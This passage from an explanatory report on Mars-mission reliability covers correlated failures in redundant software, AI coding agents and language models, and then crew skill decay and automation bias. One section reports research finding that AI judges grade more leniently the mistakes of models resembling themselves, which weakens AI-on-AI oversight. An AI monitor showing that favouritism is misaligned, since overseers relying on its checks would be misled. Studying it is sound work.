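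Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, for which four universities, including Knight's own, produced 20 versions of another program. According to Knight and Leveson, the developers used a method close to the one used in Los Angeles, one of the critics was on the team, and the study also found that the versions did not fail independently. The critics reasonably objected to the size of Knight and Leveson's programs, which averaged 554 lines. Nobody knows how well the results apply to a program of a million lines. But the critics produced no experiment in which failures passed a statistical test for independence.

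Knight and Leveson never concluded that N-version programming was useless, though people, particularly in the United States, have often cited their 1986 result as a reason to avoid it. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs that vote, which is about 17 times lower. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some of the voting trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

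### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically why separate work does not produce independent failures. The idea is that some inputs are harder than others for almost everyone. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the chance that a newly written program fails on it. The argument then has four steps:

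1. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. Call this average m.
2. Two authors work separately. For any particular input, the chance that both programs fail is therefore θ(x) × θ(x).
3. For a random input, the chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)².
4. The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance.

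P(both fail) = m² + variance of θ

The first term, m², is the value expected under independence. A variance cannot be negative, so two programs can match that value only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that a tenth of inputs are hard, each causing a program to fail with probability 0.1, and that the rest never cause a failure. One program then fails on 0.1 × 0.1, or one input in 100. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on one input in 10,000. They actually both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which is ten times as often. The difference, 0.0009, is the variance of the failure probability across inputs. If the first program has failed, the input must be hard, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 1 percent to 10 percent.

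The table keeps the failure rate of a single program at one in 100 and concentrates the difficulty in fewer and fewer inputs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a program fails on a hard input | Both programs fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | the same |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times as often |
| 2% | 50% | 1 in 200 | 50 times as often |
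| 1% | 100% | 1 in 100 | 100 times as often |

In the last row, a second program does not help because every programmer makes the same mistake. In the second row, it cuts total failures to a tenth, and a third program would cut them to a tenth again if any one of the three could do the job alone. The beta-factor model would not show that further gain because it assumes a shared cause always disables every unit.

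Engineers cannot use the formula to predict the reliability of a particular pair of programs, because they would need dozens of programs for the same job to measure θ. The formula is useful in practice because it shows why they should not simply multiply failure rates. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 inputs, engineers cannot assume that a system using both will fail once in a million unless someone has measured the pair.

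### Making the difference deliberate

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both authors draw on the same pool of habits and tools. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that work in deliberately different ways, with different programming languages or test methods, for example. Each method, A and B, then has its own difficulty function:

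P(both fail) = m(A) × m(B) + covariance of θ(A) and θ(B)

The covariance measures how far the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If the second team's hard tenth in the earlier example were entirely different inputs, the two programs would never fail together, which is better than independence. If half of the hard inputs were the same for both teams, both programs would fail on one input in 2,000, five times the rate that independence predicts but half the rate for two teams with the same method.

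In practice, two programs probably can't be made to fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real project. They expect different methods to have somewhat different weak points, so deliberate variety should work better than accidental variety when both methods are about equally good. But if method B is much worse than method A, two programs made with A may fail together less often than one of each.

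In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood extends the argument to hardware, where difficulty varies with the operating environment. For example, two identical pumps would both be more likely to fail in an unusually hot compartment, while pumps that work on different principles might have trouble under different conditions.

### The shuttle's backup, and Orion's

The space shuttle had five identical computers. During launch and landing, four ran the same primary program, which IBM had written, and compared their results. The fifth ran a backup program that Rockwell had written separately. The backup could get the shuttle to orbit or back to the ground but did little else, and an astronaut had to press a button to engage it. No crew had to do so in 135 flights.

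The backup had to monitor the primary computers' data traffic and stay synchronised with them so that it could take over at any moment. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the shuttle's first scheduled launch, it could not synchronise. The cause was an old mistake in the way the primary software started up. Each time the first primary computer came on, it had about a one in 67 chance of setting its timing slightly wrong, and the others would then follow it. The four primary computers agreed with one another, so comparing their results could not reveal the error. Engineers restarted the computers, which was very likely to correct the timing, and Columbia launched two days later.

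In this case, the dissimilar backup exposed a mistake that the four identical programs shared. However, the mistake mattered mainly because there was a backup to synchronise. Without a backup, the shuttle would have had a simpler system and would probably have launched on time, but it would have had no protection against a serious bug in its primary software.

Orion, the capsule for NASA's Artemis Moon missions, has four primary flight control modules that all run the same flight software. Each module contains two processors that check each other, and if their results differ, the module stops sending output so that another can take over. Orion also has separate, simpler backup software, which runs on a different type of computer and so should escape a design flaw in the primary modules. The shuttle's backup software was also separate and simpler, but it ran on the same type of computer as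 the primary software, so a design flaw in the processors could have affected both. Neither vehicle's backup offers much protection if the engineers who wrote the requirements for both the primary and backup software misunderstood the task.

### Programs written by different AI agents

Engineers could get more variety by having different AI agents write several versions of a conventional program, or by carrying different AI models and running them side by side.

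It is now practical to test on a large scale whether different programs fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification, but used AI agents instead of students. They combined 23 models in five coding systems with three programming languages, for 69 attempts, and 48 of the programs passed the 200-case screening. In a million further cases, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the coding system did not remove the overlap. Of the 158 pairs from different coding systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

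Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle will contain them when they form a long, flat triangle.

Ron and colleagues then had every possible trio of the 48 programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68 percent of the trios never failed. One bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two sound programs would outvote it. The trios that did fail averaged about 415 failures each, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed nearly all the mistakes that only one program made, but it had almost no effect on the mistake that programs shared.

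The experiment covers one small, old specification. It is directly relevant to spacecraft, though, because engineers who use different coding agents to write a primary program and its backup might believe the two designs are independent.

### Different models with the same wrong answer

Running different models side by side raises a slightly different question, because models give answers and advice that a crew may compare. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, asked how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used three sets of data:

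| Data | Models | Items per model | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace multiple-choice questions | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm multiple-choice questions | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Pairs of CVs and job descriptions | 20 | 1,800 | not applicable (ratings) | not applicable |

For the CVs, Kim and colleagues compared each model's ratings with human ratings and again found strongly correlated errors. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across different companies and architectures. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has disclosed any connection between them.

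The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally plausible, which is rarely true of a well-made exam. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than the models. This makes little difference to a crew comparing two diagnoses, because an emergency could also have a plausible but wrong explanation.

Suppose two models are each wrong about 10 percent of diagnoses, half of one model's errors are also errors for the other, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. They will agree on the right answer in 85 percent of cases and on the same wrong answer in 3 percent, so when they agree, they are wrong about once in 29 times. If their errors were independent, and they had a one in three chance of picking the same wrong answer, that would fall to about once in 245. Agreement is still useful, because either model alone is wrong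 once in ten times, but agreed answers are wrong about eight times as often as a crew that assumed independence would expect.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in another way. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so they built a score that subtracts this expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

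A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The score also reflects which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

They also tested what happens when one model marks another's work, as an onboard model might when checking a repair plan. Nine models judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy, so a checker of this kind is most lenient towards the mistakes it would make itself. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a more capable Llama model 67 percent.

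Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and most of their data came from multiple-choice questions. Work from 2026 extends the result to other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independence predicts less than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts that into an equivalent number of independent judges:

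9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges (1 / 0.39). The formula gives about 1.4 for two models, which is probably the most a small ship would carry for one job.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) provides some evidence in favour of variety. Across 67 frontier models, at least one model correctly answered almost every multiple-choice question, so a perfect method of choosing among their answers could have got nearly all of them right. However, with that many models and a short list of options, at least one will often be right by luck. In open-ended mathematics and code, and in science questions without answer options, every model got some of the same problems wrong, and no method of voting or choosing can recover those. Estimates based on comparing models in pairs were too low, putting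 the share of such problems at between an eighth and two-fifths of its real size. A crew with an unexplained pressure drop has no list of options, so the open-ended results are probably the better guide.

None of these studies involved a spacecraft. Two models specially trained on a ship's equipment might be more alike than general models, because they would learn from the same manuals and simulated faults. They might also make far fewer mistakes. In the Eckhardt and Lee formula, a lower average failure rate can reduce the chance that both models fail together, even if a larger fraction of the remaining failures coincide.

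### What a dissimilar backup costs

The aircraft industry has never agreed on whether separately written software is worthwhile. Airbus used it in the flight controls of several airliners. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversation between software and systems engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

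Writing a second version of a program roughly doubles the cost of coding but not the total cost, because both versions can share one set of requirements. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with commercial-quality software in which a second version masked about 70 percent of the failures of the first. The same money could instead be spent testing the first version further, but testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that remain after long testing are the rare ones.

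The number of tests engineers can run also limits how reliable they can claim the pair to be. To be 99 percent confident that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, they need about 4,600 tests without a failure. They need about 46,000 for once in 10,000, and about 4.6 million for once in a million, which is the rate at which two programs would fail together if each failed once in 1,000 demands and their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability levels that life-critical software needs. With AI models, engineers would have to repeat the tests after updating either model, because an update could change how often both fail together.

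A different backup system would have further drawbacks on a Mars ship. If it runs on a different type of computer, it needs its own spares, whereas one spare can replace any of several identical machines. A second computer also uses power and gives off heat. The crew would have to learn both systems in the same limited training time, and would rarely use the second one.

### A second AI model or a simple set of rules

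A rule-based backup for life support might only keep cabin pressure, oxygen and carbon dioxide within fixed limits. It would probably differ from an AI model more than a second AI model would, because its designers would derive its behaviour from engineering limits instead of examples. It would also be small enough to test far more thoroughly. But it would handle many situations badly because its designers would not have foreseen them.

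The Littlewood and Miller formula can show when that exchange is worthwhile. In the invented figures below, the primary AI model mishandles one emergency in 1,000, and control always passes to the backup when that happens.

| Backup | Fails on its own | Fails when the primary has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | 1 in 1,000 | always | 1 in 1,000 |
| Different AI model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
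| Simple rules | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 |

In this example, the rules fail 20 times as often as the second model overall, and they fail ten times as often in the emergencies that defeat the primary as in the average emergency. They are still the better backup. The second model would be better only if the rules failed in more than half of the emergencies that defeat the primary. None of the studies above measured how often a language model and a rule-based controller fail together, so the advantage of simple rules is a reasonable inference from the theory, not an experimental result.

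The AI and the simple rules could still fail together. A faulty sensor that both used would mislead both, and a wrong limit in the requirements would affect both. An error in the code might also affect both if AI agents had written the rules as well as the software around the model. Simple rules also cannot replace everything the AI does. They could keep a cabin breathable for a while, but they could not work out why a scrubber had failed or write a repair procedure. That work would require either a second AI model, with all the overlap described above, or people.

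When systems disagree, something has to decide which one to trust. Three programs can vote, but a disagreement between two shows only that one of them is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that handled this by stopping. When the two programs controlling the flaps and slats of the Airbus A310 disagreed for too long, the system disconnected and the pilots followed a backup procedure. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Stopping is safe for a train, but life support has to keep supplying air while engineers investigate. On the shuttle, the astronauts decided whether to switch to the backup. A Mars crew could make the same decision, but to make it well they would need to understand the life-support system well enough to tell which computer was wrong.

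## How crew skills fade during a long mission

If two computers disagree, astronauts would have to remember how the life-support system works to tell which one is wrong, and their last lesson on it might have been two years earlier. Barshi and Dempsey, two NASA training researchers, report that astronauts forget some of the skills they learned before flying to the International Space Station, even though those missions are much shorter, and that controllers make up for the loss by helping them in real time. A Mars crew would go longer without practice, and help from Earth would come too late for anything urgent.

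Researchers have studied this kind of skill decay on Earth for more than a century. The best measurements from space cover only manual spacecraft docking, so most of what follows about life support is extrapolation.

### What people forget first

Forgetting is usually fastest at the start. People lose much of what they have just learned within minutes or hours, more over the following days and weeks, and comparatively little of the rest after that, according to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*. Psychologists often describe this pattern with a power function, which has roughly this form:

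share retained = a × T^(−b)

T is the time since learning, a is the share a person remembers after one unit of time, and b sets how quickly that share falls afterward. The table measures T in days and uses invented values for a (0.8) and b (0.15).

| Time since training | Share retained |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 80% |
| 1 week | 60% |
| 1 month | 48% |
| 3 months | 41% |
| 1 year | 33% |
| 32 months | 29% |

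The person in this example forgets as much on the first day as in the next six days. Each time the elapsed time doubles, they lose about a tenth of what they still remember, so the loss between one year and 32 months is less than 5 percentage points. Barshi, Dempsey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Effects of Long-Duration Space Flight on Training Retention and Transfer* that the real numbers depend on the material and on how well the person first learned it.

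Barshi and colleagues also distinguish facts from practised procedures. People forget facts sooner but can apply them more widely. They remember procedures longer, but practising one helps little with another that has different steps. For example, an astronaut who knows that a blocked filter reduces airflow can use that knowledge with any fan on the ship, but practice at changing one particular filter mostly helps with changing that filter.

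Practised procedures do not seem to fade as sharply at the start as the power function suggests. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, found less loss in the first week or two than an earlier review that included other kinds of skill. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article on the same research, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half their gains from training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed, and 11 months by a mixture of the two. Someone out of practice might therefore work at nearly the old pace but make more mistakes.

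Tatel estimated that accuracy gains would disappear after 15 months and the other gains after 27 to 30 months. These periods are all shorter than a 32-month Mars mission, but the estimates assume that skill declines in a straight line, and relatively few studies ran for that long. Some skills also fade much faster than others. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept an estimated 76 percent of their gain in speed and 68 percent of their reduction in errors after a year. By contrast, Tatel cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

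People usually recover a faded skill in far fewer attempts than they needed to learn it. This helps refresher training, but it also means that many studies understate the initial loss, because they average scores over several attempts and people start relearning during the first. The first score is more relevant to an emergency such as an air leak, which an astronaut might have only one attempt to seal.

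### Docking practice on Mir and the station

Spacecraft usually dock automatically, but cosmonauts learn to do it by hand in case the automatic system fails. In December 2015, a fault forced Yuri Malenchenko to dock a Soyuz capsule manually with the International Space Station. A Russian and German experiment called PILOT has tested this skill since the 1990s, first on Russia's Mir station and later on the International Space Station.

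*Performance Assessment in the PILOT Experiment* (Johannes, 2016) describes how the experiment scored cosmonauts' flying in a simulated Soyuz. The cosmonaut steered with the same hand controllers as in the real spacecraft, using only a camera view of the station, with no display of speed or distance. The software compared 12 measures of position and movement with the ranges experts considered safe, and lowered the score for any time spent outside them. It scored each phase of the flight separately, then combined the scores, giving more weight to the later phases.

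| | Mir, 1996–2001 | Space station, 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmonauts | 5 | 12 |
| Practice in orbit | Sporadic | Monthly |
| Simulated flights per session | 3 | 5 |
| Mean accuracy, whole flight | 0.634 | 0.875 |
| Mean accuracy, final approach and contact | 0.814 | 0.839 |

Preliminary results from some Mir missions suggested that performance fell below the safety requirements after a break of about 90 days. This is the most direct evidence of skill decay in orbit, but it comes from only a few members of a group of five.

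The difference in average accuracy between the two stations is weaker evidence of decay. Mir cosmonauts already scored lower before launch, so skill loss in orbit cannot explain the whole difference. The first of them had barely used the simulator, because it arrived while they were in space. The Mir cosmonauts also kept improving after they came home, which suggests they were still learning. Later crews had better graphics, although the simulated spacecraft moved the same way. They also used the same software in their regular docking training. Johannes attributes their higher scores mainly to more practice. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of monthly sessions in orbit from that of better preparation on the ground.

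The two groups scored almost equally on the final approach, the part that matters most for safety. When Johannes excluded a few extreme scores, all from Mir, the Mir cosmonauts were slightly ahead, at 0.853 to 0.839. Most of the overall difference must therefore have come from the earlier manoeuvres, flying around the station and lining up with the docking port. However, the final-approach score combines the last metres of flight with the moment of contact. When Johannes analysed them separately, the approach was about equally good on both stations, but the contact was significantly better on the newer one, where cosmonauts also met all the safety limits at contact more often. So the near-equal scores do not show that sporadic practice was good enough.

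Johannes, Bronnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Operator's Reliability During Spacecraft Docking Training on Board Mir and ISS*, added a third group, who trained on the station between 2015 and 2018, for a total of 32 people. They also measured how hard each person's body was working, using signs such as heart rate and skin conductance, and calculated:

reliability = accuracy × (1 − effort)

A cosmonaut with an accuracy of 0.85 and an effort of 0.4 would score 0.51. At the same accuracy, an effort of 0.6 would lower the score to 0.34. The average score was 0.45 on Mir and 0.51 on the space station, where it did not decline during a mission. Johannes and colleagues conclude that the skill deteriorates within three months without practice and recommend five simulated flights at least once a month. The steady scores suggest that monthly practice is enough, but they do not show that it is necessary,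 because no comparison group on the station went without it.

### The collision of June 1997

On 25 June 1997 Vasily Tsibliyev, Mir's commander, was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards the station by remote control when it hit the Spektr science module. The collision ruptured the hull, and the crew came close to abandoning Mir. The crew had last received formal training four months earlier, and Barshi's NASA evidence report, *Risk of Performance Errors Due to Training Deficiencies*, lists the time since training as one of several causes of the collision.

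The docking was a test of TORU, an existing manual system. Cargo ships normally used a Ukrainian automatic docking system, but Russia could no longer afford it, so mission control told the crew to try TORU instead, according to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*. An earlier test had failed, and the cargo ship had narrowly missed the station. Controllers suspected that the radar was part of the problem and had it switched off for the second attempt, according to Science Notes' *Today In Science History*. Tsibliyev therefore had to judge the approaching ship's distance and speed from the picture sent by its television camera. He realised too late that the ship was closing too fast, and his last attempt to avoid the station failed.

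Tsibliyev had been in orbit for 136 days and was chronically short of sleep. He had asked to drop out of a sleep study for that reason, but mission control had refused. The Independent's *Nowhere to Run* reported that the cosmonauts blamed Mir's ageing hardware and that the cargo ship may also have been overloaded with rubbish. The Russian commission cited many factors and blamed neither Tsibliyev nor mission control, according to The Irish Times' *Overwork led to `Mir' problems, report says*, but The Independent reported that Tsibliyev and his crewmate Alexander Lazutkin were fined for human error.

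Lost skill could well have contributed to the accident. Four months is longer than the 90-day break that harmed performance in PILOT, though PILOT's simulator represented a Soyuz. *Collision in Space*, an analysis of the accident, notes that Mir had no simulator for practising with TORU. But it also reports that instructors had rated Tsibliyev among the best TORU operators, and he had docked a Soyuz at Mir by hand earlier that year.

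The PILOT results also show how hard it is to dock with only a picture to go by. Johannes estimated that, even in the simulator, a cosmonaut's next docking had an average chance of about 80 percent of staying within all the safety limits. A rested pilot fresh from training could also have failed that day, and a working radar might have allowed even a tired pilot who was out of practice to succeed. Lost skill was probably one of several causes, and nobody can say how much difference it made.

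### What weightlessness does to performance

Astronauts can also do a job badly for reasons unrelated to practice. Months of weightlessness affect movement, balance and the sense of tilt. To find out how much this affects control of a vehicle, researchers in Houston tested eight male astronauts before launch and about a day after they landed from an average of 171 days in space. In a moving simulator, the astronauts drove three kilometres of winding mountain road as fast as they could while trying to stay in the right-hand lane.

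After landing, the astronauts crossed into the wrong lane more often, stayed there longer and took more time to correct each mistake. The study, published in 2019, used two comparison groups to test other explanations. Twelve people who had stayed on Earth took the same tests with the same gap of about eight months, and nine others took them after 30 hours without sleep. Neither group drove worse than before. The astronauts were back to normal at their next test, three to five days after landing.

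Such a quick recovery suggests a temporary physical effect more than a forgotten skill. The astronauts' reaction times had not changed, and they could still weave between cones as well as before. But they were about 10 percent slower at placing small pins with the left hand, and they followed a moving target less accurately while also typing in numbers.

The comparison does not completely rule out lack of practice as an explanation. The people on Earth had a long break from the simulator, but they presumably kept driving their own cars, which the astronauts could not do. The first test after landing also gave the astronauts some practice before the next one.

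For a Mars crew, these physical effects would matter most in the first days after landing, when the astronauts might have to start up the habitat's air and water equipment. They might manage each job alone but struggle to do two at once. Mars has weaker gravity than Earth, so they could recover differently there. Practice in orbit would not prevent these physical effects, although the researchers recommended refresher training shortly before landing. During the voyage, forgetting is likely to be the greater problem.

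### The study that never reached orbit

NASA planned to measure how well astronauts retain their training in space, using two computer tasks on a 16-month schedule. It approved the study for the space station, and the astronaut on a one-year mission was to be the first participant. About a month into that mission, shortly before the tests were to begin, NASA dropped them from the schedule. It later cancelled the flight phase. Barshi and colleagues could report only the part done on Earth, with 11 astronaut candidates, nine people similar to the candidates in age, health and education, and 26 university students.

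In one task, the participants typed four-digit numbers. They practised the same 100 numbers six times each, in two sessions three months apart. Six months after the second session, they typed 50 of the old numbers mixed with 50 new ones, first with the right hand, as in training, and then with the left. Two months later they took another right-hand test and then one in which letters stood for digits, so that "badg" meant 2147.

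At six months, the participants took an average of 2.79 seconds for an old number and 2.84 seconds for a new one. At eight months, they took longer because they had to translate letters, averaging 4.07 seconds for old numbers and 4.44 seconds for new ones. They therefore still had some memory of the practised numbers, even when they used the other hand or saw the numbers in another form. But the advantage at six months was only about a twentieth of a second, and for the right hand alone, the closest match to the training, it fell just short of statistical significance.

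The other task was to track the last direction each of eight imaginary astronauts had moved. Participants gave the right direction 61 percent of the time at six months and 39 percent at eight. At eight months they also had to count backwards from 100 in threes, so the drop is not a measure of forgetting.

The clearest result was that the astronaut candidates did better than the students, especially on more demanding tasks. Across both tests of the tracking task, the candidates were right 60 percent of the time and the students 44 percent. Much of what psychologists know about memory comes from experiments on students, so NASA cannot assume those results apply to its crews. Barshi and colleagues concluded that the gaps in knowledge were wider than NASA had assumed. The study did not test anything as complicated as repairing a pump, and it could not show whether astronauts forget faster in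 space, where poor sleep, noise, confinement and high carbon dioxide levels might all affect memory.

### The skills that life support needs

Docking requires continuous manual control, but life support rarely does, and few astronauts ever operate the station's air and water equipment by hand. A Mars crew would mainly need skills in diagnosis, repair and procedures for rare emergencies. Dozens of specialists on the ground now hold much of that expertise, so the crew would first have to learn some of it and then retain it.

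The crew would have few chances to use their emergency skills. At the station's average rate of urgent anomalies, a 32-month mission would have four or five, or about one every seven months. Even if all of them called for the same skill, the time between uses would be about as long as people take to lose half of their gains in accuracy. But a failed oxygen generator and a leaking cooling loop need different skills, so the crew would probably use most of their emergency procedures once or never.

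Each kind of work would fade in its own way:

- **Diagnosis** depends heavily on facts, such as which valve feeds which tank and what a normal pressure looks like. People forget these relatively quickly, but a manual or an AI adviser can supply them again. It is harder to replace the experience of having tracked down many faults, which tells an engineer what to check first.
- **Repair** depends more on practised movements. Routine maintenance should keep general skills alive, such as working with tools and connectors in weightlessness. It would do less for an unusual job, such as opening a unit that station crews replace whole.
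- **Emergency procedures**, such as isolating a leaking module, leave little time to look anything up. The crew would have to remember the first few steps and get them right on the first attempt.

Fading skills threaten life support less than docking in one respect. A pilot in the last seconds of an approach cannot stop to read, but a crew with several hours of clean air in the cabin can study a drawing or rehearse a repair before touching the equipment. Fading skills become dangerous when a fault is both urgent and unfamiliar, or when the reference material or the AI adviser is wrong. Someone who has forgotten how the system works can still follow instructions but will be slower to notice a bad one.

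### How much refresher training can do

Occasional practice slows the loss of skill, at least for accuracy. Tatel found that people kept their accuracy better if they had even a few chances to perform the task in the meantime, but this did not help them keep their speed. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* reviews studies in which people who trained in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in spaced sessions kept the skill better than those who had a single course. Many of these studies followed people for only a short time, and several had a moderate to high risk of bias.

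But a crew cannot practise everything every month. Suppose that a Mars ship has 60 rarely used procedures, each takes an hour to rehearse, and two of the four astronauts need to know each one. One full round would take 120 working hours, or 30 for each astronaut. Monthly practice would therefore take up most of a working week every month, while practice twice a year would take five hours a month. The crew would have to choose, and the time available in an emergency is a sensible basis for choosing:

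| Time before harm | Example | Suitable training |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Isolating a leaking module | Frequent drills from memory |
| Hours | Restoring a stopped air scrubber | Occasional practice, with a checklist |
| Days or longer | Rebuilding a pump | A lesson and rehearsal just before the job |

Training just before a job suits tasks the crew can postpone or predict. Johannes similarly suggests that continuous docking training does not seem necessary if the crew needs the skill only at the end of a three-year mission, and that a program that finds each person's weaknesses and suggests suitable practice would be more useful. To schedule this training, NASA would need to know how fast each skill fades. Pieters and Zaal (2019), in *Training for Long-Duration Space Missions*, call for researchers to measure those rates, which nobody has yet done for life-support work in space.

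The quality of refresher training matters too. In February 2005 the ground sent the station refresher training for an experiment on measuring dust. According to Barshi and colleagues, the training was three PowerPoint slides, and the crew had so many difficulties that the experiment ended early. According to Barshi's evidence report, astronauts who served as medical officers also had no formal review of their whole course when NASA assigned them to another mission. Nobody formally assessed how well the onboard refresher lessons worked over the long term either.

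Onboard simulators can offer more realistic practice. For the PILOT sessions that began in 2015, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a new docking simulator, 6df, named after the six degrees of freedom in which a spacecraft moves and turns. Its laboratory hand controllers replaced the original Soyuz ones and worked the same way, and cosmonauts checked that the simulated craft handled like a real one. Scores stayed steady, which suggests that a fairly small system can maintain a difficult manual skill. The station also has an onboard robotics trainer.

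A docking simulator needs an accurate model of how one spacecraft moves, and the goal is always the same. A simulator for diagnosing life-support problems would need a varied supply of faults with realistic readings for each, perhaps taken from old station records. NASA's typing experiment gives some reason to think that practice can help even if the simulator does not look or feel exactly like the real equipment, but typing numbers is far simpler than finding a leak. The exercises would also be limited to faults that their designers had thought of.

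Using the ship's AI to create the crew's training exercises would also carry a risk, though no experiment has tested it. If the exercises and the AI relied on the same model of the life-support system, a mistake in that model could mislead both the crew and the AI. The astronauts would feel confident after regular practice, but they would tend to miss the same faults as the AI they were supposed to check. Exercises based on recorded failures, or written by a separate team, would be less likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

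Astronauts would also have to keep taking the exercises seriously. Johannes and colleagues describe motivation as a central problem, because cosmonauts practise docking knowing they may never need it. Life support training would face the same problem for longer, particularly if automation had run the air and water equipment without trouble for a year or more.

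## How relying on automation weakens judgement and skill

Reliable automated equipment makes practice seem unnecessary and removes the everyday work that would have kept a crew in practice. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who see people as unreliable automate as much as they can, but designers make mistakes too, and they leave people whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes her warning that this can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought given to supporting the person who does them.

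Automation leaves operators with two main jobs, watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to find the fault, and manual skill, at least, deteriorates without use. In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator moving a plant to a new setting makes as few adjustments as possible and the plant settles smoothly, while a beginner keeps overshooting the target in both directions. An expert who has only watched for a year may have slipped partway back to a beginner's level. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that people also need time to switch from watching to acting.

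Automation could leave astronauts with little practice at handling urgent alarms. At the space station's average rate, a 32-month voyage would bring roughly 77 alarms requiring immediate action, or about 19 for each of four astronauts taking turns. If software resolved nine in ten of them (a figure assumed for illustration), about eight would remain, and each astronaut would handle two, some 16 months apart. Those two would probably be harder than average, because the software would have dealt with the familiar ones.

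### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Relying on automation can harm performance in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Reduced practice takes the longest to cause problems, because skills usually fade over months.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance on automation "misuse". They list workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the things that affect how well people monitor it. Researchers often call poor monitoring of a trusted machine "complacency".

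Automation bias affects how people use a machine's advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight and gave some of the students a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed 3 percent of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were always correct.

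Automation may also prevent people from learning a skill at all. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators still monitored the automated plants of 1983, and that later generations would not have the same skills. A new Mars ship might never have such operators, because if software ran the life support from the first day, nobody on board would have run it by hand for long.

A fully trained astronaut could follow bad advice on the first day of a mission, and more training on scrubbers would not necessarily prevent it. An afternoon's experiment can detect automation bias but cannot measure the effect of a year without practice.

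### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots are a good group for studying how skills fade without practice, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising computers. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on routine and unusual flights, removing the automation in stages. With the autopilot off, pilots steered by hand but still followed the computer's directions. Next, they had to work out the directions from their instruments. Finally, with all the automation off, they also had to keep track of where they were and where they should be going.

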